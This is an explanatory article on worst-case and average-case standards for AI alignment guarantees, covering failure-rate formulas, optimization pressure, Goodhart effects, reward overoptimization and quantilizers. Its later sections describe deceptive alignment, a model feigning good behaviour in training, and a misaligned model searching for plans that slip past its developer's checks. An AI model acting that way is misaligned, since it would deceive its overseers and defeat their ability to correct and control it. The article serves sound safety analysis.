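# Worst-case and average-case standards for AI alignment guarantees

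## What a guarantee about an AI system's behavior states

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. A guarantee about such a system's behavior can be average-case or worst-case. An average-case guarantee bounds the system's expected loss over a stated distribution of inputs, where the loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every input or situation in a stated set. A system can have a nearly perfect average and still fail every time on one particular input, so the choice of standard matters most where a single failure would be very harmful.

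Computer scientists distinguished worst-case from average-case standards long before anyone applied the distinction to alignment. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, judge an algorithm by its performance on either its hardest input or its usual ones. Goldreich's *Average Case Complexity, Revisited* suggests that "typical-case" might be the better name for the second approach. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every key, since a cipher that most attackers can break doesn't protect its users. Researchers in robust machine learning train image classifiers against the most damaging small change to a picture. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, brought the distinction into alignment in essays from 2018, arguing that a powerful system may quickly do irreversible damage even if it fails only rarely or only on unfamiliar inputs.

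### The four parts of a guarantee

In an invented example, a company runs an AI coding agent that edits files and runs commands on its customers' machines. The agent performs one million tasks a day and must never destroy data it isn't authorized to touch.

Every guarantee about an AI system's behavior has four parts: what counts as a failure, which situations it covers, what failure rate it tolerates, and what evidence supports it. Suppose a company requires that its AI agent never destroy files. The company has to decide whether overwriting a file counts as destroying it, whether moving it to a recoverable trash folder does, and whether the agent has failed if the user's own instructions were ambiguous. The requirement might cover only the tasks that customers ordinarily send, or it might include a project in which an attacker has planted misleading instructions. "Never" could mean zero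 failures, or it could mean less than one in a billion tasks. The evidence might be a month of logs, a team of people paid to break the agent, or a mathematical proof. Two guarantees with the same headline number can differ in any of these parts.

Technical work usually defines failure with a checker that labels outputs. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call this checker a safety oracle, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their mathematics works for any of these, provided that a harmful output stays harmful whatever follows it. Permanent deletion meets this condition, but a deletion that the agent reverses a minute later does not, unless the company still counts it as a failure.

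The resulting guarantee is only as good as the checker. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for bounding how often a language model's responses satisfy a given property, explicitly makes its guarantees relative to the specification, the precise statement of the behavior to be established. Suppose the company checks each task by comparing the list of files on a machine before and after. A command that empties a remote database would pass that check, so a very low measured failure rate would not be evidence that such commands are rare. The company also has to choose whether to count failures caused by confusion or only those in which a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

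A limit on failures is not enough to make a system useful, because an agent that declines every task would satisfy it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, therefore define a high-stakes setting by both an average-case measure of how well the system does its job and a separate notion of catastrophic failure that it must avoid. In their experiment, the system's job was to continue short stories. A catastrophe was a continuation that got past a filter and in which a character was injured, and human raters judged whether the filtered stories were still good.

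In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use "safety case" to mean a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A test result can be part of this rationale, but someone still has to argue that the result supports the claim.

### The formulas

Let f be the model, x an input and y an output. For the coding agent, x is the task and everything the agent can read while doing it, and y is everything the agent does. A language model's output is normally partly random, so f(x) is a distribution over outputs and y is one draw from it. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss, and let F(x, y) equal 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise.

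The average-case guarantee is then

E[ℓ(x, y)] ≤ ε, with x ∼ D and y ∼ f(x).

The guarantee states that if inputs are repeatedly drawn from the distribution D, the model's long-run average loss is at most ε, a small number that the user of the guarantee picks. How well this protects against disasters depends on the scale of the loss. If a clumsy edit counts as a loss of 1 and a destroyed database as a loss of 1,000, an expected loss of at most 0.01 per task allows, on average, at most one destroyed database in 100,000 tasks. If a destroyed database also counts as a loss of 1, the same bound allows one in 100 tasks.

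Replacing the loss with F gives a bound on the probability of failure:

Pr[F(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε, with x ∼ D and y ∼ f(x).

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a quantity of this form, the probability that an input drawn from a formally specified distribution leads to an output with some yes-or-no property. The bound still concerns an average over all the inputs in D. For an input x that occurs with probability D(x), it limits the failure probability to ε/D(x), which is no limit when D(x) is at most ε.

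The worst-case form removes the pooling:

Pr[F(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε for every x in X, with y ∼ f(x).

Here X is a set of inputs, and the guarantee does not depend on how often each one occurs. With ε = 0, the guarantee is absolute. An exact zero is hard to achieve for a language model that samples its outputs because, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, even a well-aligned model usually assigns a tiny probability to harmful text.

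Two models with only ten possible inputs show how far these standards can differ. Model A always fails on input 10 and never fails on the other nine. Model B fails one time in twenty on every input. Suppose that in ordinary use input 10 occurs once in a million draws.

| Failure rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | 0.0001% | 5% |
| If all ten inputs are equally likely | 10% | 5% |
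| On the worst input | 100% | 5% |

Model A looks very good in ordinary use, fifty thousand times better than model B, but it fails completely on input 10. The rows of the table compare the same two models and differ only in the weight given to input 10.

That suggests a fourth kind of guarantee, which covers moderate changes in the mix of inputs:

Pr[F(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε for every distribution D′ near D, with x ∼ D′ and y ∼ f(x).

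The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how "near" is defined. One option is to allow any D′ under which no input becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under D. Model A's failure rate can then rise to at most 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Another is to allow any D′ that moves up to 1% of the total probability to other inputs. The worst such D′ moves the full 1% onto input 10, which raises model A's failure rate from one in a million to slightly over one in a hundred. If only D itself counts as near, the guarantee is the ordinary bound on failure probability, and if every distribution on X counts, it is the worst-case guarantee, since some distribution puts all its weight on the worst input.

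Other standards also fall between the extremes. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard risk, which is the expected loss above, and the adversarial risk, which robust machine learning tries to reduce. The adversarial risk is the average, over the data points, of the loss under the most damaging allowed perturbation of each point. Because it averages over data points, a guarantee about it is weaker than a bound for every input. Robey and colleagues relax it further by ignoring a fraction ρ of the perturbations around each point, so that with ρ = 0.01 a classifier has to cope with 99% of them. They do this because a few rare perturbations may account for most of the performance lost by requiring full robustness. Ignoring those perturbations is sensible when they arise by chance, but not when an attacker can choose them.

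A comment on the forum post *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* mentions a related idea, quantile-case performance. Engineers who run large web services already use it when they track how slow the slowest one percent of requests are.

### Randomness in inputs and in outputs

The formulas contain two sources of chance, the draw of x from D and the draw of y from f(x), and a single failure rate combines them. Suppose two versions of the coding agent each destroy data in one task out of a million. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on every task. The second always destroys data on one task in a million and never does on the rest. If tasks were drawn independently from the usual mix, the two versions' logs would look the same.

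The two agents stop looking the same once somebody chooses the task. An attacker who finds the second agent's bad task can trigger the failure at will, but the first agent has no such task to find. The first agent meets the worst-case formula with ε at one in a million, while the second fails it completely.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the two sources apart by giving each query an elicitation probability: the chance that an output sampled for that query shows the behavior in question. They can then measure the largest elicitation probability among a set of queries, or the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, and both measures tell the two agents apart. (Nazeri and colleagues describe this work as concerned with the choice of prompt and not with the model's own randomness. That seems unfair, since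 the elicitation probability is defined over sampled outputs.)

Other work holds one source of randomness fixed. Wu and Hilton have the model always pick its highest-scoring next token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). A given input therefore either leads to the behavior or doesn't, and only the choice of input is random. Nazeri and colleagues instead fix a single prompt and bound the probability that the model's sampled answer is harmful.

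They also sampled answers from one model to one prompt at two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how readily a model picks less likely words. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A guarantee about a language model therefore has to specify the sampling settings along with the inputs. A company that tests its agent at one temperature and sells it at another has tested a different f from the one it sells.

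### Many tries

If each try fails with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)^n.

If the coding agent averages one failure per million tasks and performs a million tasks a day, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once on a given day. When np is small, this chance is approximately np, so cutting the failure rate a thousandfold lowers the daily chance to about one in a thousand.

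AI systems usually receive far fewer queries in testing than in use. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. A behavior that never appears in testing can easily appear on the first day of release, even if the kind of input stays the same.

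Real queries don't all have the same p. For a fixed list of queries with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues use the more general expression 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), which they call the aggregate risk. It reduces to the formula above when all the probabilities are equal, and otherwise it is larger than that formula would give for the same average. Run model A from the table once on each of its ten inputs and it is certain to fail, though its average failure rate over the ten is 10% and the simple formula gives only 65%. (For ten independent random draws from the ten inputs, 65% is correct.)

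Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. If a software update gives the agent the same confusing folder layout in thousands of tasks at once, failures will cluster, so fewer days will have any failures, but those days will have many more. The product np is still an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure, but it doesn't indicate how many failures will occur together.

### A failure rate and the confidence in it

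A high-probability guarantee claims, with a stated confidence, that an agent fails at no more than a stated small rate. An example is "at most one failure in a million tasks, with 95% confidence." People estimate the failure rate from tests, and the 95% describes the testing procedure, which would produce a correct bound at least 95% of the time if it were repeated many times. It does not mean that the agent behaves well on 95% of tasks. Learning theorists also prove bounds that combine a failure rate and a confidence level.

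The upper bound that data can support for a failure rate can be much higher than the observed rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of statistical methods for certifying language-model outputs, reports a case with one violation among 261 setups that a method had approved. The observed rate is about 0.4%, but the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 2.1%, more than five times as high. A Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to calculate, from the number of failures and the number of trials, a range that contains the true failure rate with a stated confidence.

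For a given prompt, the method of Wadhwa and colleagues explores the tree of possible responses, adds up the exact probabilities of those that pass and those that fail the check, and treats unexplored responses as undecided. The resulting upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure are certain, given the model and the checker, so they need no confidence level. Extending the results from single prompts to a population of prompts does require one. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial prompts from a distribution, called a prompt risky if the probability of a violating response exceeded a set threshold, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky, across all the tasks and models they tried. This finding of danger has the same components as a guarantee of safety: a checker, a distribution of prompts, a threshold for each prompt, a share of prompts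 and a confidence level.

The confidence level accounts only for chance in which evaluation cases are drawn from the test distribution. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that this distribution matches the one in deployment, but acknowledge that the two can differ in practice. If the company tests its coding agent on public open-source projects and then sells it to hospitals, more testing on open-source projects will narrow the interval, but the interval will still describe only the agent's behavior on such projects.

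## Deciding whether average-case performance is enough

### When mistakes are cheap and training continues

Good average performance is enough when no single decision or small group of decisions matters much and the developer can keep retraining the system on its mistakes. Christiano (2021) calls this the low-stakes setting in *Low stakes alignment*. Suppose the coding agent works only on copies of its customers' projects, and a person approves each change before it reaches the original. When a new programming language becomes popular, the agent may handle it badly for a few weeks. The company adds the tasks from those weeks to the training data and the errors become rare, so the customers lose only some time. Nobody has to anticipate the new language, because the company trains the agent on the tasks it receives.

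Christiano's goal is for a system's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". Here ρ is the largest difference in utility that a single decision can make, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes a given decision into account. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average shortfall per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

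With k = 1 and a constant of 1, the shortfall after 10,000 decisions is at most 100ρ. That is trivial if ρ is the loss from a clumsy edit, but if ρ is the loss from wiping a hospital's records, the bound is useless because it allows a loss equal to wiping the records of a hundred hospitals.

The reasoning behind the formula compares the system with an aligned one, one decision at a time. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned from then on. Write y_t for its actual output and y_t* for the aligned one. The total shortfall is then the sum over all steps of

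U_t(y_t*) − U_t(y_t).

Each term is the loss from a single decision, which training can reduce. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model through many small corrections, provably keeps the sum within the bound if the loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold if training can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

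The argument rests on that proviso and two other assumptions. One is that AI systems do little harm before retraining, so they must not be able to corrupt their own training or take control faster than people can correct them. The other is that the trainer has a good objective. Christiano's derivation supposes that the trainer can compute U_t exactly, but he concedes that nobody can, since some consequences take years to appear. He chose the low-stakes setting largely to isolate this problem. He also warns that even if every change is slow, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. A reader who later reviewed the essay considers low-stakes alignment mostly solved by existing techniques, but offers no test of whether trainers would recognize such gradual harm.

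Outside this setting, stakes are high, meaning that one failure can do more damage than later training can repair. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's division, suggests a retraining delay of one to three months. At a million tasks a day, the coding agent would perform 30 to 90 million tasks in that time, so a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would happen dozens of times before the company corrected it. Whether the company can accept this depends almost entirely on what the failure destroys.

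### How a search makes rare failures common

Even a very low failure rate in tests may not last once a system searches for outputs that score well. Suppose that for each task the coding agent writes many candidate plans, a scoring program rates them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. One plan in a million is disastrous because it makes the software pass its tests by deleting the database they check, and the scoring program rates this plan above all others. A tester who examines randomly drawn plans will almost never see it, so the average loss over those plans will look very low.

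| Plans compared for one task | Chance that the agent carries out the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The numbers come from the formula 1 − (1−p)^n, which also gave the chance of at least one failure in n tasks. In that case one bad task sat among hundreds of thousands of good ones, but here the agent discards the harmless plans and carries out the bad one, so its failure rate *per task* rises from one in a million to 63%. The cause is optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for high-scoring options. More optimization pressure creates a distribution shift even when customers send the same tasks as before, because the plans the agent carries out are no longer typical of the plans the tester examined.

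In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant (2018) makes the same point with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts draws below −4.)

His second example concerns small errors in the target. If you draw ten numbers at random from between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, it will usually be near 0 or 1, with about equal probability, and changing the target to 0.501 makes hardly any difference. With a million numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly right next to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly right next to 0. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore barely affects a weak search but decides the outcome of a strong one. Garrabrant wants developers to understand AI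 systems as thoroughly as engineers understand rockets, but he doesn't conclude that they must be certain of safety, which he calls an "impossibly high standard".

### Why the highest-scoring option may be a bad one

The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that maximizing an imperfect score usually selects a disastrous plan, because the maximum tends to lie at an extreme of the space of options. Anything the score leaves out gets pushed to whatever value allows more of what the score counts. His example is an AI system whose goal is to produce smiles. Making as many smiles as possible requires making each one as small as possible, so the highest-scoring solution is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces.

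Yudkowsky expects simple repairs to fail. Suppose a machine has to fill a cauldron, and its designer gives it a score of 1 if the cauldron holds four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that flooding the workshop earns no extra points for extra water. If flooding raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, a machine that maximizes its expected score will still flood the workshop. If the designer forbids flooding, the machine's search will move to the next extreme solution that nobody thought to forbid.

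A system can therefore behave well as long as it has few options. *Context disaster*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the condition formally. Let V be the real value of an outcome, with V = 0 if nobody runs the system, and let U be the score the system maximizes. Let Π₁ be the set of plans it can consider during testing and Π₂ the larger set it can consider later. The problem arises when the plan with the highest U in Π₁ has an expected V above zero but the plan with the highest U in Π₂ has an expected V below zero. The coding agent fits this description if the company tests it with 1,000 candidate plans per task and then gives customers a version that compares a million. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to 63%, although the scoring program is the same.

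Such effects are often called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2018, and two of them matter most here. In *regressional* Goodhart, the score equals the real value plus independent noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. If value and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. This shortfall is harmless, since a higher score still predicts a better option. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches options outside the range where score and value are correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that it is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply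 as a system scales up.

### Measurements on language models

The best-known measurements, from 2022, used models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot to raise the predicted score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to compare the predicted score with the true one at every stage, but this would have required too many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

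They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. To express how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

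R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score goes on rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points.

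Independent noise that is normally distributed or confined to a very narrow range only makes the gains smaller, so it could not have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues don't rule out a role for other kinds of noise, but they mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation. Periodic retraining should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and training a new proxy m times during optimization adds βd log m to the final gold score. This is an example of the low-stakes remedy, although Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit rather than measuring it.

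One result goes against the expectation that more capable systems exploit a flawed score more. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two model sizes are too few to settle the question. The experiments also tracked average quality, so they are evidence that score and value diverge under optimization, but only indirect evidence that the result would be a disaster. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

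In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Overoptimization evidently still occurs without an explicit reward score.

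How far a proxy score can usefully be optimized depends on how much data it was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted closely, though for their smallest proxy log M without the square root did about as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M, so by this formula it raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n, so the number of candidates worth sampling can grow at most roughly in proportion to M.

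Their theory also adds a necessary qualification to the optimization argument. In their mathematical model, an ideal proxy gives an average score to any response that the data provides no information about. Searching harder against such a proxy brings no further gain but does no damage. The damage comes from proxies that give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar responses.

### Rare but enormous errors

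Hard optimization of a score can be merely wasteful or actually harmful, depending on how large the score's errors can be and how often they occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and the strong Goodhart's law, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which one applies. A tail is heavy if enormous errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied the same issue for models trained with a limit on KL divergence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) summarizes both works as showing that the outcome depends on how thick the tail of the error is compared with the tail of the goal.

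A limit on KL divergence may not help, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a language model produces a certain kind of output once in a trillion times, that the reward model overrates this output by a million points, and that training raises its probability to one in a thousand. The average reward goes up by 1,000 points, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling. The other 99.9% of outputs are as good as before. If the error had an exponential tail, an output this rare would be overrated by only about 28 points, and the same change would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

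This is a problem for average-case guarantees, because a model can stay very close to a well-tested one by this measure while the probability of its worst output rises a billionfold. Whether reward models in use make errors this large is an empirical question, but it can't be settled with ordinary accuracy tests, which contain almost no outputs from the tail.

### When a search does not reach the flaw

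The optimization argument requires that the search find the disastrous option and that the score favor it. The example stipulates both. If the scoring program rated the disastrous plan at random, comparing a million plans would leave the failure rate at one in a million. If it rated the plan below average, more searching would make the failure rarer. Optimization selects for whatever scores well, including safety when the score measures it correctly.

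The first condition fails if the search is too weak. An agent that compares 20 plans carries out the disastrous one at most once in 50,000 tasks, which may be tolerable in some uses but not in others. But counting samples can underestimate the strength of a search that learns as it goes. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, so training can move in small steps toward an output that the original model would practically never have written. Other people may also do the searching, as when they beat superhuman Go programs with odd moves that ordinary opponents never try. A model produced by a powerful training process does not necessarily search for anything when it runs.

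In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the case where the search is as strong as possible. In their model, a designer conveys limited information about what people value, and an agent with full knowledge of its environment picks the plan that scores best on the resulting proxy. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that rates only outcomes leads to catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. To make the objective safe, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information.

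These theorems are about an agent that finds the best of all possible plans, which corresponds to the bottom of the table and beyond. They don't show how close present systems are to that limit. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable results, so the practical task is to find a limit that people can state and check.

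### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, called quantilization, in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans that human engineers would write. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. With q = 0.01, it chooses a random plan from the best-scoring 1%.

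This choice makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Nobody needs to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. In the coding example, the disastrous plan has a base probability of one in a million, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 carries it out at most once in 10,000 tasks on average, however highly the scoring program rates it. The average-case guarantee still holds after the search, but it is a hundred times weaker. A limit on KL divergence doesn't provide this protection, because it restricts only the average change and can let the probability of a single output rise a billionfold.

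Taylor's rule is also the best available if the harm from each action is completely unknown. To guarantee that expected harm stays within 1/q times its base level, whatever harm each action does, a system must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. The highest expected score under that limit comes from making the top-scoring fraction q of actions 1/q times as likely and never choosing the rest. Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar limit, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. A company that already picks the best of 100 answers from a well-tested model can therefore multiply the tested failure rate by 100 to get a valid upper bound on the failure rate of the chosen answers, for the same mix of tasks.

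Yudkowsky's objection to machines that aim only for "good enough" is weaker against quantilizers. He objects that such a machine may accept any plan above a threshold, including a plan to build another machine that maximizes. A quantilizer can also pick that plan, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would, so it will rarely do so if human engineers almost never write such a plan.

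Quantilizing lowers performance. If scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million samples averages about 4.9. A quantilizer also cannot produce a kind of plan that the base distribution practically never contains, which rules out much of what people hope to get from very capable systems. Lowering q recovers some performance, but the base distribution then has to be proportionally safer. To keep the chance of disaster below one in a million with q = 0.001, the company needs a base rate below one in a billion and evidence that the rate is that low.

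The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a task separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but the agent must then commit to a plan before it sees how the first steps turn out.

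## Separating a worst-case requirement from worst-case assumptions about risk

A company can require that its coding agent not destroy data on any task, including tasks written by an attacker, without predicting that an attacker will write such a task this year. Evidence that attacks are rare is relevant to that prediction, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the requirement.

A worst-case requirement doesn't depend on worst-case assumptions about risk, and the assumptions don't imply the requirement. An engineer may think an attack very unlikely and still insist on a worst-case requirement because some of the company's customers are hospitals. An insurer may assume that attackers will target every customer when it sets its prices, yet need only a bound on the average claim.

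People use the phrase "worst-case thinking" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in December 2021 after noticing that he had mixed up two reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as they can. The post lists several distinct reasons. Mary Phuong, who helped with it, proposed reducing the list to two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus your efforts on the futures in which they do? The answers can differ, because it can be right to work on a bad future even if it is unlikely.

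### Reasons to believe that things will go badly

One reason is that somebody or something is working to bring about the bad outcome. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the proposed actions of an AI system with unintended goals. The system will probably find a harmful action that all ten overlook. Because the system is selecting for harmful actions, their rarity doesn't make it safe. Garrabrant warned against ignoring such selection in *Optimization Amplifies*. A case for safety would need evidence that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that none are available, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. The company could show, for example, that its agent has no access to the live database, or that getting in requires guessing a random 128-bit key.

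The adversary doesn't have to be malicious or even a person. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The dialogue's security expert argues that optimization is what matters, because it pushes a system into strange states that accidents would rarely produce, including some the designer never imagined. She adds that if a system cannot misbehave at all, the attacker's cleverness makes no difference.

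Training can also go badly without any such pressure if most of its possible results are bad. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. They argued that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well during training so that training doesn't change that goal. As Shlegeris points out, this argument doesn't assume that the training process searches for misaligned models. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half.

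Answering this second argument would require evidence of how often training produces a misaligned model when developers repeat it with different data and random starting points. Counting paths doesn't show this, because training may follow some paths far more often than others. Developers also can't measure the frequency just by watching how their models behave, since a deceptively aligned model would behave well while they watched.

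Ryan Greenblatt suggested a more general reason for the list: people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. The relevant evidence is the track record of similar people making the same kind of forecast. If they have usually been accurate, there is little optimism to correct.

### A rare bad model and a search for a bad plan

The two reasons that Shlegeris had confused were pressure towards a bad outcome and a high proportion of bad outcomes. The distinction matters because a developer faces different problems before and after a misaligned model exists. Training isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model, so the risk depends on how common such models are among its possible results. But a misaligned model may look for any harmful plan that the developer has failed to block.

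Suppose training yields a misaligned model 1% of the time. If a company trains one model and uses it, the risk that the model is misaligned is about 1%. The risk is no higher just because training could produce a misaligned model, and a change in training that makes this half as likely halves the risk.

Now suppose that the model is misaligned, that each dangerous plan it could try independently has a 1% chance of getting past the company's checks, and that the model can tell in advance which plans will get past. The chance that it finds at least one that will after examining n plans is 1 − 0.99^n.

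| Dangerous plans examined | Chance of finding a gap if checks block 99% | Chance if checks block 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

If a model can examine 1,000 plans, the overall risk is 1% × 99.996%, so checks that block 99% of plans barely reduce it. Closing nine-tenths of the remaining gaps lowers the risk to 0.63%, but almost all of that reduction disappears if the model can examine 10,000 plans.

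These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the model can recognize a gap without being caught. If the model has to try a plan to learn whether it works, and the company shuts the model down after the first blocked attempt, it gets a single try. The overall risk is then 1% × 1%, or one in ten thousand. Blocking most of the plans can therefore be useful, but the company needs evidence about what the model can find out before acting.

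The 1% figure for training also has a weakness, because a developer can accidentally select for misaligned models. Suppose the developer retrains until a model passes a behavior test, and that misaligned models always pass while aligned models, being clumsier, pass half the time. About 2% of the models that pass will then be misaligned. If aligned models pass only one time in ten, the share is about 9%.

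### Reasons to focus on bad futures

Cryptographers make pessimistic assumptions that they don't believe. When they invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, they asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Shlegeris imagines somebody objecting that this is unrealistic because most people's messages have no eavesdropper. The cryptographer can agree and still use the assumption, because a method that works against an eavesdropper who reads everything also works against one who reads less. If no such method exists, the cryptographer learns that people have to protect their messages in some other way. The assumption also simplifies the problem by replacing a complicated distribution of possible eavesdroppers with a single simple one.

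Alignment researchers do the same when they design a training method assuming they will have no tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't depend on them.

The way to argue against this kind of pessimism is therefore to show that it makes the problem impossible or every solution impractical, not that the bad case is rare. This is a serious risk in machine learning. If future data can be related to past data in any way at all, no learning method can reliably predict better than chance, so a researcher has to choose which parts of the problem to be pessimistic about. Likewise, assuming that an attacker can write any text at all may rule out every useful language model.

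The reference page *Security mindset* recommends that arguments for a computer system's security make as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and end in a meaningful guarantee. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. With three assumptions at 99% each, it is 97%. The page's advice is about how to argue that a system meets a requirement, so someone who expects few attacks can follow it as well as someone who expects many.

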